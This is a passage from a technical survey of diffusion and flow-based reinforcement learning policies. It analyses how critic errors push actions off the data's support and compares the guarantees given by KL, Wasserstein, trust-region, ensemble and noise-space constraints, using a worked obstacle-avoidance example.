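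Gradient descent may not find this solution. If the critic's estimates are flat between a cluster and the collision zone, their slope at an ordinary swerve is zero and the actor leaves that swerve unchanged. If they rise steadily towards the obstacle, every swerve moves towards it. If they rise only close to the zone, the first actions to move are those already on the bridge. A one-step actor has no later denoising steps that could bring a displaced action back towards the data.

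### Guiding each denoising step

A third approach follows from the logarithm of the target density. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_a\log\pi^*(a|s)=\nabla_a\log\beta(a|s)+\frac1\alpha\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

A diffusion network already estimates the first term on the right, so the critic's gradient can be added to it without backpropagating through the sampler. However, sampling requires this gradient at every noise level, and the critic was trained only on executed actions, not on noisy ones.

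In *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) describe an earlier method, Diffusion Actor-Critic (DAC), that applies the critic directly to half-denoised actions. They object that the environment never receives these intermediate points, so the points have no reward or next state of their own and matter only through the executed actions they can still become.

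The obstacle example shows the mismatch. At the noise level where ᾱ is 0.25, about 38% of the noised recorded actions fall in the collision zone, although almost none of the original actions do. Another 20% lie beyond ±1.3, where the critic has almost no training data. Even a perfect critic would score the noised actions in the collision zone as collisions, although denoising would turn most of them into swerves. If the critic overrates the collision zone, direct guidance follows that error in more than a third of the noisy samples.

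Selim and colleagues define the value of a noisy action x at level k as the average value of the actions it can lead to:

$$Q_{\text{noisy}}(s,x,k)=\mathbb E\big[Q(s,a)\,\big|\,x,k\big].$$

They prove a formula for its gradient, which for Gaussian noise simplifies to

$$\nabla_xQ_{\text{noisy}}(s,x,k)=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(a,\,Q(s,a)\,\big|\,x,k\big).$$

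The gradient of a noisy action's expected value points towards the better of the possible outcomes. Suppose left swerves are worth 10, right swerves are worth 8, and the noisy action is 0.85 with ᾱ at 0.25. The action has about a three-quarters chance of having come from a right swerve, so its expected value is about 8.5. The gradient is about −0.5, which points left, towards the better swerve. A critic applied directly to 0.85 would score it as a slightly tight right swerve. Even if the critic's estimates were accurate, its gradient would probably push the sample further right, away from the obstacle and towards the worse swerve.

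To estimate the gradient, the program continues the sampler several times from the same noisy action and scores only the results. The actor then minimises, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\|\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon\|^2+c\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon_\theta^{\top}\nabla_xQ_{\text{noisy}}\Big],$$

where c sets the strength of guidance. The second term shifts the predicted noise against the critic's slope, so subtracting that noise moves the sample towards higher values.

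This method can still produce more off-support actions, because a completed sample may fall in the collision zone and the critic may overestimate its value. Averaging limits the effect of a rare error. Exact guidance towards π* would replace the average with α log 𝔼[exp(Q/α) | x], which is affected much more by a rare action with a very high estimate.

On two large simulated mazes, the new method scored 77.8 and 78, compared with 50.3 and 55.3 for DAC. Its total score across nine locomotion tasks was 861.7, compared with 836.4 for DAC. These scores support the argument only indirectly, because they measure returns rather than the critic's errors on noisy actions. Selim and colleagues also found that very strong guidance made learning worse. They attribute this to policies choosing actions outside the data, where the critic is unreliable.

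### Clipping and choosing among samples

Some errors put an action outside the range the robot can execute. The original form of MeanFlow, which adds a learned displacement to the source noise, had this problem when Wang and colleagues (not the group that created Diffusion-QL) trained it with a critic. If the displacement is near zero at the start of training, the action is almost pure noise. Each component of a standard normal vector has about a 32% chance of falling outside [−1, 1], so with eight components, the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

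If the action limit is 1, clipping turns an output of 1.7 into 1. When the actor's gradient passes through the clipping, it is zero beyond the limit, so it can't bring the output back. When the gradient bypasses the clipping, it relies on the critic's estimate for 1.7, an action the robot can't take.

Wang and colleagues compared the original version with their own, which outputs the action directly, on a simulated task in which a four-legged robot plays football. At first the two versions had similar scores and flow-matching losses, but the original's outputs went much further outside the permitted range. Its performance later fell sharply, which they attribute to inaccurate value estimates. The versions differ in the form of the network as well as the amount of clipping, so the comparison does not isolate the harm done by clipping.

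*Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues, 2026) instead passes the flow's output through the hyperbolic tangent, which always gives a value between −1 and 1. This prevents invalid actions, but the policy can still reach the gap between two modes, which usually lies inside the permitted range.

A critic can also favour off-support actions without a gradient. For the next action in the critic's target, Wang and colleagues draw K actions and keep the one with the highest estimate. If 0.4% of samples fall in the bridge, at least one collision appears among five candidates 2% of the time, and among 20 candidates 7.7% of the time. If the critic rates collisions even slightly above swerves, this selection picks a collision whenever one is among the candidates. In their tests, raising K from 1 to 5 improved scores considerably,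 but 20 could lower them. They attribute this to less variety among the chosen actions, but more frequent selection of overrated actions could also be the cause.

### Learning by trying the action

An online learner can correct an overestimate only after trying the action. A policy that drives at the obstacle 0.4% of the time has its first collision after 250 obstacles on average. If the program then draws batches of 256 at random from a million stored transitions, it uses that collision about once every 3,900 updates. The car may hit the obstacle again in the meantime, which adds another collision to the stored data.

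Some methods speed up this correction by trying the most promising actions first. Gao and colleagues, for example, collect data by sampling several candidate actions and executing the one with the highest estimated value. This tests actions whose value is overestimated early on, which is useful in a simulator but dangerous on a road.

Online training can repair poor offline policies. Wang and colleagues' revised MeanFlow policy went from 0% to 82% success in a giant maze and from 3% to 95% on a two-cube task, with the same network and training objective. Both tasks are simulations, where a failed attempt uses only computing time. Final success rates also don't measure how many bad actions the policy tried during training.

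### What replaces the dataset online?

Online training from scratch has no recorded actions to clone. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Reverse Flow Matching*, aim for the policy that maximises the critic's estimate plus a reward for randomness. The behaviour policy disappears from the target:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\;\propto\;e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

When the target leaves out the drivers' density, the policy's safety in the obstacle example depends entirely on the critic. Suppose the permitted actions run from −1.5 to 1.5. If the critic gives them all the same value, a third of the sampled actions are collisions, because the collision zone covers a third of the range. If it gives collisions a value 0.7α higher than swerves, the share rises to one half, whereas a target that includes the density requires a difference of 15α to reach that share. If it gives collisions a value 10α lower than swerves,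 the share falls to about 2 in 100,000.

Ordinary flow matching can't train this policy directly, because it needs samples from the target. Li and colleagues start from an intermediate point x and ask which noise could have produced it. On the straight path at time t, noise z implies the action (x − (1−t)z)/t. The program draws several noise vectors, weights each by exp(Q/α) at the action it implies, and trains the velocity towards

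$$\frac{x-\mathbb E[z\,|\,x]}{t}.$$

The critic has to score these implied actions, including ones the policy has never executed. Li and colleagues show that another family of methods, which averages the critic's gradients instead of the noise, estimates the same target. They combine the two approaches to reduce random error.

Blessing, Celik and Neumann (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-Point Flow Matching*, use the critic only at actions that the current policy has finished generating. Each round generates an action a, computes the critic's slope there, mixes the action with fresh noise to get x_t, and trains the velocity towards

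$$\frac{x_t}{t}+\frac{1-t}{\alpha t^2}\,\nabla_aQ(s,a).$$

This avoids scoring half-denoised actions. Blessing and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is a fixed point, so an exact update leaves it unchanged. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach that policy from any starting point. "Optimal" here means optimal under the critic's current estimates, even if those estimates are wrong.

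Mirror-descent methods penalise distance from the current policy instead of from the data. In the version of Gao and colleagues, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a|s)\,e^{Q_k(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

The reference moves with the policy, so persistent errors accumulate. An excess of α repeated for 15 rounds raises the collision rate from 3 in 10 million to about one half, the same as an excess of 15α in one round. Starting from a 0.4% bridge, the rate reaches that level in six rounds. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total, so this approach relies on new experience to correct the critic between rounds.

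The policy also has to sample an overrated action before that action can affect the update. With 16 candidates per state, a policy with 0.4% of its samples in the bridge draws at least one collision 6% of the time, while a policy that drives like the recorded drivers does so about 5 times in a million. Gao and colleagues weight the candidates by exp(Q/α) and raise α when one or two of them take most of the weight, which limits how much a single overrated sample can influence one update.

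Lv and colleagues keep a data constraint in online learning by using the policy's own past experience. They maximise the critic's estimate while pulling the flow towards good actions in the replay buffer, the store of everything tried so far. The strength of the pull is proportional to

$$\max\big(Q^{\beta^*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a'),\,0\big),$$

where the first term is the estimated value of the stored action a under the best behaviour in the buffer, and the second is the estimated value of the current policy's action a′. The pull stops when the policy's own action has the higher estimate. That leaves room for improvement if the estimate is right. If the critic has overrated an off-support action, the constraint disappears just when it is needed.

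### Does fine-tuning stay near the pretrained actions?

Many robot policies are first trained by behavior cloning and then improved through online learning. Blessing and colleagues keep these policies near the pretrained flow because critics trained offline are reliable only near the data. Their target is the pretrained density multiplied by exp(Q/α). Since the pretrained density stays fixed, repeating the update with the same critic doesn't move the target further away. But that density includes the flow's bridge between modes. If the bridge holds 0.4% of the probability, a Q-value 5.5α higher there than elsewhere is still enough to raise its share to about half.

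Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization (DPPO) is one of a group of methods that, according to Blessing and colleagues, estimate policy gradients through the denoising process, usually with a limit on each update. PPO, the algorithm DPPO is named after, limits updates using the ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the old policy's. Nahim and colleagues explain that PPO removes the incentive to change that probability further once the ratio moves too far from 1. A common setting allows a change of about 20%. If the bridge's 0.4% probability of a collision grew by 20% every round, it would reach one half after 27 rounds.

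A limit on each update can't guarantee that a policy stays near its pretrained actions over a long training run. The policy may still stay near them if the critic is accurate or the run is short. Success rates before and after fine-tuning don't show whether it has moved away, since a policy can improve by choosing better among its demonstrated actions or by discovering new ones. A direct test would measure how far the fine-tuned policy's actions are from the pretrained policy's in the same states.

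## What do penalties for leaving the data guarantee?

A flawed critic can lead a policy to choose off-support actions, so most offline methods add a penalty to discourage this. Some penalise the policy for differing from β, and others lower the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions. For a given critic, maximising value minus a weighted penalty gives the policy with the highest estimated value among all those whose penalty is no larger than its own. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on which policies a limit on the penalty rules out.

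### How much does a KL limit allow?

ReFORM (Zhang et al.) proves that if KL(π‖β) is finite, the support of π lies inside the support of β. Otherwise, π would give positive probability to a set of actions where β is zero. The ratio π/β would be infinite on that set, so KL(π‖β), which is the average of log(π/β) under π, would be infinite too.

They also prove that the converse fails, because a policy can stay inside the support and still have a KL divergence above any number M. Suppose β gives some set of actions a total probability q below e⁻ᴹ, and the policy takes only those actions, in the same proportions as β. The ratio π/β is then 1/q everywhere on the set, so the divergence is log(1/q), which is greater than M.

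Suppose the left-hand route is better, but only one driver in a million takes it. A policy that always goes left has a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With the original drivers, a policy that always hits the obstacle has a divergence of about 15.1 nats. The KL penalty is therefore nearly the same for a rare good choice and a rare disastrous one.

The guarantee about support covers only actions with zero density. In the obstacle example β is positive everywhere, so a finite divergence excludes nothing, and only the size of the divergence limits collisions. To find that limit, sort all actions into two outcomes, collision and no collision. Let q be the drivers' collision probability, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and p the policy's. Merging actions into outcomes can't increase a KL divergence, so

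$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta).$$

If the limit is 1 nat, the largest collision probability p it allows is about 0.086. The first term is then 0.086 × 12.6, or 1.08, and the second is about −0.08. A policy reaches this limit if it collides 8.6% of the time, about 300,000 times as often as the drivers, and does everything else in the same proportions as they do.

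| Limit on KL(π‖β), in nats | Highest possible collision rate | Highest possible share of right swerves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.13% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 72% |
| 0.69 | 6.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 100% |

The last two columns are separate maxima. A limit loose enough to let the policy commit to one route also allows a 6% collision rate, although the policy would collide that often only if the critic overrated collisions.

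More careful drivers would help little. If they collided a thousand times less often, a limit of 1 nat would still allow a collision rate of 5.5%, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of q. The quality of the clone of β matters more, because in practice a method measures the divergence from that clone. If the clone puts 0.4% of its actions in the bridge, a limit of 1 nat allows a collision rate of 29%.

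### Small moves into the gap

Some methods limit the Wasserstein distance instead, usually W₂, the root mean square distance that probability has to move. A limit on W₂ doesn't keep a policy within the support of β. Zhang and colleagues prove that if some actions lie outside that support, then for any ε above zero, some policy within ε of β takes such actions.

To build such a policy, take a share δ of β's probability and move it to a region outside the support. If the root-mean-square distance of the move is D, then

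$$W_2(\pi,\beta)\;\le\;D\sqrt{\delta},$$

and any δ up to (ε/D)² keeps the policy within the limit.

In the obstacle example, moving 1% of the actions from the centre of a cluster to the edge of the collision zone gives a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.5 × √0.01 = 0.05, which is half the standard deviation of a cluster. Swerving right every time gives a distance of about 1.4, because half of the probability has to move from −1 to +1. Moving every swerve to the nearest edge of the collision zone gives about 0.5. A Wasserstein limit loose enough to let the policy always choose one route therefore also lets it collide every time.

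This applies to Flow Q-Learning, because its distillation loss is at least the squared Wasserstein distance (W₂²) between the actor and the flow. A small loss therefore means a small distance, but it doesn't guarantee that the actor stays in the support.

### A bound from behaviour cloning

The KL divergence in the other direction, KL(β‖π), is what maximum-likelihood cloning minimises. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, use it to bound the probability of leaving the support. Let δ be the probability that π gives to actions where β is zero. Inside the support, π equals (1 − δ)π_I, where π_I is the policy rescaled so that its probability there sums to 1. Substituting this into the divergence gives

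$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\pi_I)-\log(1-\delta)\;\ge\;-\log(1-\delta),$$

and therefore

$$\delta\;\le\;1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\beta\|\pi)} .$$

A divergence of 0.01 limits off-support actions to 1.0%, a divergence of 0.1 to 9.5%, and a divergence of 1 to 63%.

If β has full support, as in the obstacle example, δ is zero for every policy and the bound gives no information about collisions. The same two-outcome argument, applied to collision and no collision, gives a bound on the collision rate. Because q is so small here, this bound is almost the same as the one on δ, with about 0.000005 added to the divergence. For the single Gaussian clone, whose divergence is 1.6, the bound is 80% and the true collision rate is 38%.

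A more serious problem is that nobody knows the divergence of a trained diffusion policy. Even an exact log-likelihood loss would not determine it, because that loss equals the divergence plus the unknown entropy of β. Fukazawa and colleagues train their diffusion actor with the usual denoising loss and treat it as a practical proxy. That loss averages over noise levels and all states in the dataset, while the bound depends on the divergence of the sampler's output in a single state. They acknowledge that their theory gives no finite-sample guarantee.

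The critic also works against the cloning term. The full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BC}}+\eta\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{risk}},$$

where the second term falls as the critic's estimate rises. Suppose that the cloning term is the exact KL divergence, that collisions have negligible density under β, and that the critic rates them h above swerves. Giving collisions a share p adds −log(1 − p) to the loss and subtracts ηhp. The best share is zero while ηh is below 1, and beyond that it is

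$$p=1-\frac1{\eta h}.$$

An excess of 2/η is enough to make half of the actions collide. With a reverse KL penalty of the same weight (α = 1/η), this took an excess of 15/η.

The three measures can be compared on three simple policies:

| Policy | KL(π‖β) | W₂ | KL(β‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerves right | 0.69 | 1.4 | 99 |
| Copies the drivers but collides 1% of the time | 0.095 | below 0.05 | 0.010 |
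| Always hits the edge of the obstacle | 15 | 0.5 | infinite |

By every measure, the policy with 1% collisions is closer to the drivers than the policy that always swerves right, which almost never collides.

### Limiting the size of a correction

Another way to stay near the data, used by the earlier risk-averse method ORAAC, is to draw an action b from a clone and add a learned correction of length at most Φ. Fukazawa and colleagues argue that such corrections can leave the data even if the clone is perfect. The corrected action is guaranteed to stay in the clone's support only if b is more than Φ from the edge. When the support is thin or has holes, many actions are within Φ of the edge, and nothing prevents the critic from pushing them out of the support.

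They also prove a lower bound on the probability of an off-support action. If the ball of radius Φ around some action extends outside the support, and the policy's density is at least c throughout that ball, this probability is at least c times the volume of the part outside. The proof assumes much of its conclusion, because the density condition already covers the part of the ball outside the support. Training could in principle shrink the learned correction to zero near an edge of the support, so the result shows only that bounded corrections can produce actions outside it.

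Bounding the correction also limits how often the policy can take bad actions, however badly the critic overrates them. The KL penalties provide no such limit. In the obstacle example, a correction of at most 0.3 can cause a collision only if the original swerve was already within 0.3 of the collision zone, which is true of 2.3% of the drivers' actions. That share falls to 0.13% with a maximum correction of 0.2 and rises to half with 0.5. The guarantee is useful only if the maximum correction Φ is small compared with the distance from a typical good action to a bad one, and it assumes that the clone is accurate.

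### Counting off-support actions

RAMAC aims to avoid rare, very bad outcomes. Its critic learns the distribution of returns instead of only the mean, and its actor maximises the average return in the worst tenth of cases, known as the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If returns in a state lie between Z_min and Z_max, an off-support probability of δ can lower this average by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{0.1}\,(Z_{\max}-Z_{\min}).$$

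With δ at 1%, the loss could be a tenth of the whole range.

Fukazawa and colleagues illustrate the method on a problem with one state and 10,000 recorded two-dimensional actions. Eighty percent of the actions lie on a thin ring and give a reward of about 9, but each has a 5% chance of a 40-point penalty. The rest lie in a cluster at the centre and reliably give about 5. The ring has the higher mean reward, about 7, but the worst tenth of its rewards averages about −11, compared with 4.5 at the centre.

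Diffusion-QL and Flow Q-Learning, which maximise the mean, favoured the ring. ORAAC and two variants with diffusion and flow clones placed many actions in the gap between the ring and the centre. RADAC, the diffusion version of RAMAC, gradually moved from the ring to the centre without visibly filling the gap. The plots show only 1,000 samples per policy, so they could easily miss a policy that places one or two actions in a thousand in the gap. The data also included many good and bad outcomes, which made it relatively easy for the critic to learn that the ring was dangerous.

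On simulated robots, Fukazawa and colleagues counted off-support actions with a nearest-neighbour test. They measured how far each recorded action was from the closest other recorded action and took the median of those distances. A policy's action counted as off-support if it was more than three times that far from every recorded action. They ran the test for their main results and again when comparing it with other detectors:

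| Task | RADAC | ORAAC | RADAC, repeat | ORAAC, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.04% | 6.15% | 2.01% | 65.24% |
| Walker2d | 0.75% | 10.84% | 1.47% | 2.80% |
| Hopper | 0.77% | 2.68% | 0.68% | 3.71% |

RADAC has the lower rate of off-support actions in every comparison, but ORAAC's rates changed so much in the repeat that the size of the difference is unreliable. RADAC's rate was also lower on all three tasks with a different detector, based on local density. A detector that fitted a single Gaussian to the recorded actions reversed the order on Hopper, flagging 0.43% of RADAC's actions and none of ORAAC's. Fukazawa and colleagues attribute this to the detector's inability to identify gaps within the data.

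The nearest-neighbour test pools the recorded actions from all states, so steering straight at an obstacle would count as familiar because drivers steer straight on empty roads. This makes it weaker than a test of whether an action is unusual in its state. RADAC and ORAAC also use different generative models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

Fewer off-support actions did not always mean better outcomes. On the Hopper dataset in the table, a mixture of medium-level and expert data, RADAC's average return in the worst tenth of episodes was −167, compared with 375 for ORAAC. Its mean return was also lower, at 131 compared with 714. RADAC had the higher worst-tenth average on the other five datasets. The task randomly penalised the robot when its torso leaned more than 0.1 radians and ended the episode when it leaned more than 0.2, so a sequence of actions within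 the data's support could still lead to the penalty. The worst-tenth averages are based on only 50 episodes, but ORAAC also did better on this Hopper dataset in a separate evaluation.

### Penalising each denoising step

Computing KL(π‖β) for a diffusion policy would require its action densities, which have no closed form. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by comparing whole paths. Their method, BDPO, first trains a diffusion clone, then starts the actor as a copy of it. Both begin from the same noise distribution, and each of their steps is a Gaussian with the same variance. The divergence between the paths is then a sum of simple terms:

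$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{path}}=\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|m_i^{\pi}(x_i)-m_i^{\text{clone}}(x_i)\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right].$$

Here mᵢ is the mean of a step and σᵢ its standard deviation. If the two means differ by 0.1 in a step with a standard deviation of 0.2, that step adds 0.01/0.08, or 0.125 nats. The formula requires noise in every step. Many samplers add no noise in the last step, which makes the divergence between paths infinite unless the two networks agree exactly there.

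The path includes the final action, so the path divergence is at least as large as the action divergence, and any upper limit on the first also limits the second. Gao and colleagues prove that penalizing either divergence gives the same optimal policy. In ideal diffusion models, the reverse process undoes a fixed noising procedure that is the same for both policies. Once the final action is known, the earlier points therefore have the same distribution under both policies, so the path distributions differ only because the action distributions do.

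BDPO avoids backpropagating through the sampler by training a second value function for partially denoised actions. This function estimates the critic's value for the finished action minus the penalties from the remaining denoising steps, so the actor can improve one step at a time. The critic's target also subtracts the path penalty at the next state, which lowers the value of states where the policy has to depart from the clone.

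The penalty limits how far the policy can move from the behavior clone, the model trained to imitate the data. Because the clone gives every action positive density, a finite penalty on the sampling path doesn't rule out any action. If 0.4% of the clone's actions cause collisions, a penalty of 1 nat still allows a policy that collides 29% of the time. The executed action can depart further from the clone in BDPO, which draws ten actions during evaluation and executes the one with the highest estimated value.

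BDPO scored a total of 852.1 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 791.2 for Diffusion-QL. On six maze datasets it scored 502.0, compared with 417.8 for Diffusion-QL. BDPO generally scored better with weaker penalties, although a very weak one reduced performance on a walker dataset. BDPO also uses ten pessimistic critics, so its scores don't show how much the path penalty contributes.

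### A trust region around the clone

Chen, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Diffusion Policies Creating a Trust Region for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a diffusion clone to judge the actions of a separate one-step actor. The method, DTQL, takes the actor's action, adds noise to it and asks the clone to recover the original. If D is the clone's prediction, the penalty is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TR}}=\mathbb E_{s,\;a\sim\pi,\;t,\;\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\big\|D(c_t\,a+\sigma_t\,\epsilon,\,s,\,t)-a\big\|^2\Big],$$

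where c_t and σ_t set the amounts of signal and noise at time t, and w(t) is a weight. The clone is good at recovering actions like those in the data. It pulls unfamiliar actions towards the data, which produces a large error.

In the obstacle example with c_t = 1 and an ideal clone, the expected squared error at a noise level of 0.1 is 0.0025 for an action at the centre of a cluster, 0.065 at the edge of the collision zone and 0.25 in the middle of the obstacle. But at a noise level of 1, the two clusters merge, and the error is slightly smaller in the middle of the obstacle (0.39) than at the centre of a cluster (0.45). The penalty therefore works only if it gives low noise levels enough weight.

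With suitable weights, the loss is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the negative log-density of the action under the clone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss pushes the actor towards the clone's modes and that the penalty acts like a threshold on log-density. This is close to the density threshold of Kumar and colleagues. If the bound were exact and the clone perfect, moving a swerve from the centre of a cluster to the edge of the collision zone would add 12.5 nats to the loss. An actor free to choose any action would then never collide if the critic's excess were below 12.5 times the penalty's weight, and would always collide if it were above. A KL limit, by contrast, averages over the whole policy, so it allows a small share of very bad actions.

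The weights DTQL uses don't meet the condition in the proof. Chen and colleagues took these weights from an image-generation method because they had improved image quality. The threshold is therefore useful for interpreting the method, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the trained actor.

The main experiments used a Gaussian actor, whose spread usually shrank to almost nothing during training. Such an actor picks one mode in each state, so it doesn't have to cover the actions between modes in that state. But if the best route switches from left to right as the state changes, a continuous policy has to choose actions in the gap for some states in between. For the maze tasks, Chen and colleagues kept the Gaussian wide by adding an ordinary cloning term, which pulls it towards covering both modes, like the single Gaussian clone.

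Chen and colleagues also compared their trust-region penalty with a KL penalty in a two-dimensional problem with 25 clusters, where the four corner clusters had the highest reward. A one-step actor trained with the trust-region penalty chose a single corner. With the KL penalty, it covered all four corners but also produced actions along the connections between clusters. They suggest that the smoothness of neural networks may be partly responsible, which fits the geometric argument about bridges.

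On the nine locomotion datasets, DTQL averaged 88.7, compared with 88.0 for Diffusion-QL. On the mazes it averaged 73.6, above Diffusion-QL's 69.6 but below the 79.1 of IDQL, which selects among samples from a diffusion policy trained to imitate the data. DTQL's clearest advantage was speed, with all the actions for a run in one maze chosen in 0.35 seconds instead of 3.03.

### Lowering the critic's estimates

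A pessimistic critic leaves the policy free to depart from the data but lowers its reward for doing so. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train several critics, each with its own targets, and give the actor a lower confidence bound:

$$Q_{\text{LCB}}(s,a)=\operatorname{mean}_m Q_m(s,a)-c\,\operatorname{sd}_m Q_m(s,a).$$

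When the critics' estimates for an action vary widely, the large standard deviation lowers its score. Suppose the estimates average 10 for a swerve, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 12 for a collision, with a standard deviation of 4. With c = 2, the swerve scores 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 and the collision scores 12 − 8 = 4, so the actor swerves.

The lower bound is guaranteed never to overrate an action if the average estimate never exceeds the true value by more than c standard deviations. This condition can fail because the critics all learn from the same data and can share a mistake, so they may disagree little even when their error is large. If they all overrated the collision, with an average estimate of 12 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower bound would be 11, and the actor would steer into the obstacle.

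Zhang and colleagues' method depends heavily on this protection because it also adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for randomness so that the actor explores unfamiliar actions during training. The ensemble must then reject the bad ones. In a toy task where most of the data came from low-reward states, this combination gave the best results and varied little between runs. A policy penalty would have kept the actor near those low-reward states.

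Too much pessimism can make the critic undervalue good actions. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that value penalties don't always distinguish an unreliable action from a good one that is rare in the data. A penalty on one action can also lower the network's estimates for similar actions that the dataset supports, and the critic's targets then carry the low values back to earlier states. In BDPO, which uses the same kind of lower bound, values were overestimated when the coefficient c was below its best range and underestimated when it was above.

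Dong and colleagues instead correct the critic in both directions. They estimate Q^β, the return from taking an action and then following the behaviour policy, and add a fraction k of its difference from the current estimate to each target:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big]+k\,\big(Q^{\beta}(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big).$$

This lowers estimates that are above Q^β and raises those below it. Even a small k has a strong effect. In the simplest case, where one state and one reward repeat forever, the estimate settles at

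$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,Q^{\pi}+k\,Q^{\beta}}{1-\gamma+k},$$

so with γ = 0.99 and k = 0.01 it lies halfway between the policy's true value and that of β. If the policy really is better than β, the correction hides half of the improvement.

Dong and colleagues begin their error analysis with a known result that the two values are close if the policies are. If rewards are at most r̄ in size, then

$$|Q^{\pi}-Q^{\beta}|\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma\,\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \mathrm{TV}(\pi,\beta),$$

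where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of TV is 19,800 r̄. Two values can never differ by more than 200 r̄ anyway, so the bound is informative only if the policies differ by less than about 1% in every state.

The correction also needs an accurate Q^β for the action in question. Learning Q^β doesn't require the actor's choices in the next state, which removes one source of error. But if no recorded driver collided, the estimate of Q^β for a collision is an extrapolation and may be as wrong as the estimate it should correct.

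## Can restricting the noise keep every action in support?

Penalties trade off distance from the data against the critic's estimate, so a large enough overestimate can outweigh them. Another group of methods freezes the clone and learns only which noise to feed it. In the current state, the clone turns noise z into an action f(z). A second network g takes random noise w and outputs the noise for the clone, so the robot executes f(g(w)). The new policy can change how often each of the clone's actions occurs, but as long as g outputs noise that the clone could have drawn, every action is one that the clone could have produced. This looks like a support constraint with no penalty to tune.

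### Keeping to likely noise

Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020) built an early version, *PLAS* (Policy in the Latent Action Space). Its clone is a conditional variational autoencoder, which turns noise into an action in one pass. The actor outputs a single noise vector for each state and is trained to raise the critic's estimate of the resulting action. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that each coordinate of the vector has to stay between −σ and σ, where the user chooses σ. Noise in this range is likely under the clone's normal distribution, so the resulting actions should, on average, be likely under β. Zhou and colleagues tested PLAS in simulation and on a physical robot handling a deformable object, and they report better results than earlier offline methods with explicit constraints.

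Likely noise doesn't always give a likely action, though. In the obstacle example, the most likely noise value is 0, and the exact flow maps it to the middle of the obstacle, where the drivers' density is almost zero. A bound of σ = 0.5 would remove every swerve wider than 0.97, which is 62% of the drivers' actions, but keep every collision, because the collisions lie in the gap between the modes.

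An autoencoder's map is smoother than the exact flow, so it may put far more probability in the gap than the drivers' 3 in 10 million. *Let Offline RL Flow* applies the same idea with a normalizing flow, an invertible network.

### Treating the clone as part of the environment

*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to diffusion policies. Its method, DSRL, treats the frozen clone as part of the environment. The learner's action is a noise vector, which the clone turns into a movement. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can then choose the noise.

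DSRL avoids the long chain of gradients in Diffusion-QL because it only runs the sampler forwards. It doesn't change the clone's weights or need access to them, which helps if the clone is a large pretrained model. Wagenmaker and colleagues report that DSRL improved policies on real robots with little practice, and that it also worked for pretrained generalist policies. If a robot improves this way with the clone frozen, the clone could already produce better actions than the ones it usually took.

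The standard normal distribution has no outer limit, so a learner could choose noise vectors much longer than any the clone was trained on. For such noise, the clone's output is an extrapolation, and the critic's estimate of that output may be one too. DSRL therefore draws its noise from a Gaussian squashed into the range from −σ to σ in each coordinate. Zhang and colleagues point out in the ReFORM paper that this bound acts much like a penalty weight and must be tuned for each task. The tuned values they took from DSRL include 0.5 for moving one cube with a robot arm and 1.5 for moving two cubes. For a five-dimensional action, a bound of 0.5 includes about 0.8% of the clone's training noise, and a bound of 1.5 includes about 49%.

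*Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* replaces the fixed bound with a limit on how far the steered noise may depart from the clone's noise distribution. If the limit is on KL divergence and the clone is an invertible flow, this is equivalent to limiting how far the actions depart from the clone's action distribution, because an invertible map preserves KL divergence. A limit of 1 nat on the noise would allow the same collision rates as a limit of 1 nat on the actions.

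### ReFORM's ball of noise

An ideal flow from Gaussian noise can reach every action, so a support constraint excludes nothing if the clone starts from that noise. In ReFORM, Zhang and colleagues train the clone by ordinary flow matching but draw its noise uniformly from a ball (all vectors of length at most R). They set R to √d, where d is the number of action dimensions, because this gives the smallest ball that contains every permitted action when each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. In one test, varying R from a quarter of this value to four times it made no significant difference.

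The noise generator g is also a flow. It starts from a random point w in the same ball and moves it in ten Euler steps to the point z that the clone receives. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L(g)=-\,\mathbb E_{s,\,w}\big[Q\big(s,\,f(g(w))\big)\big].$$

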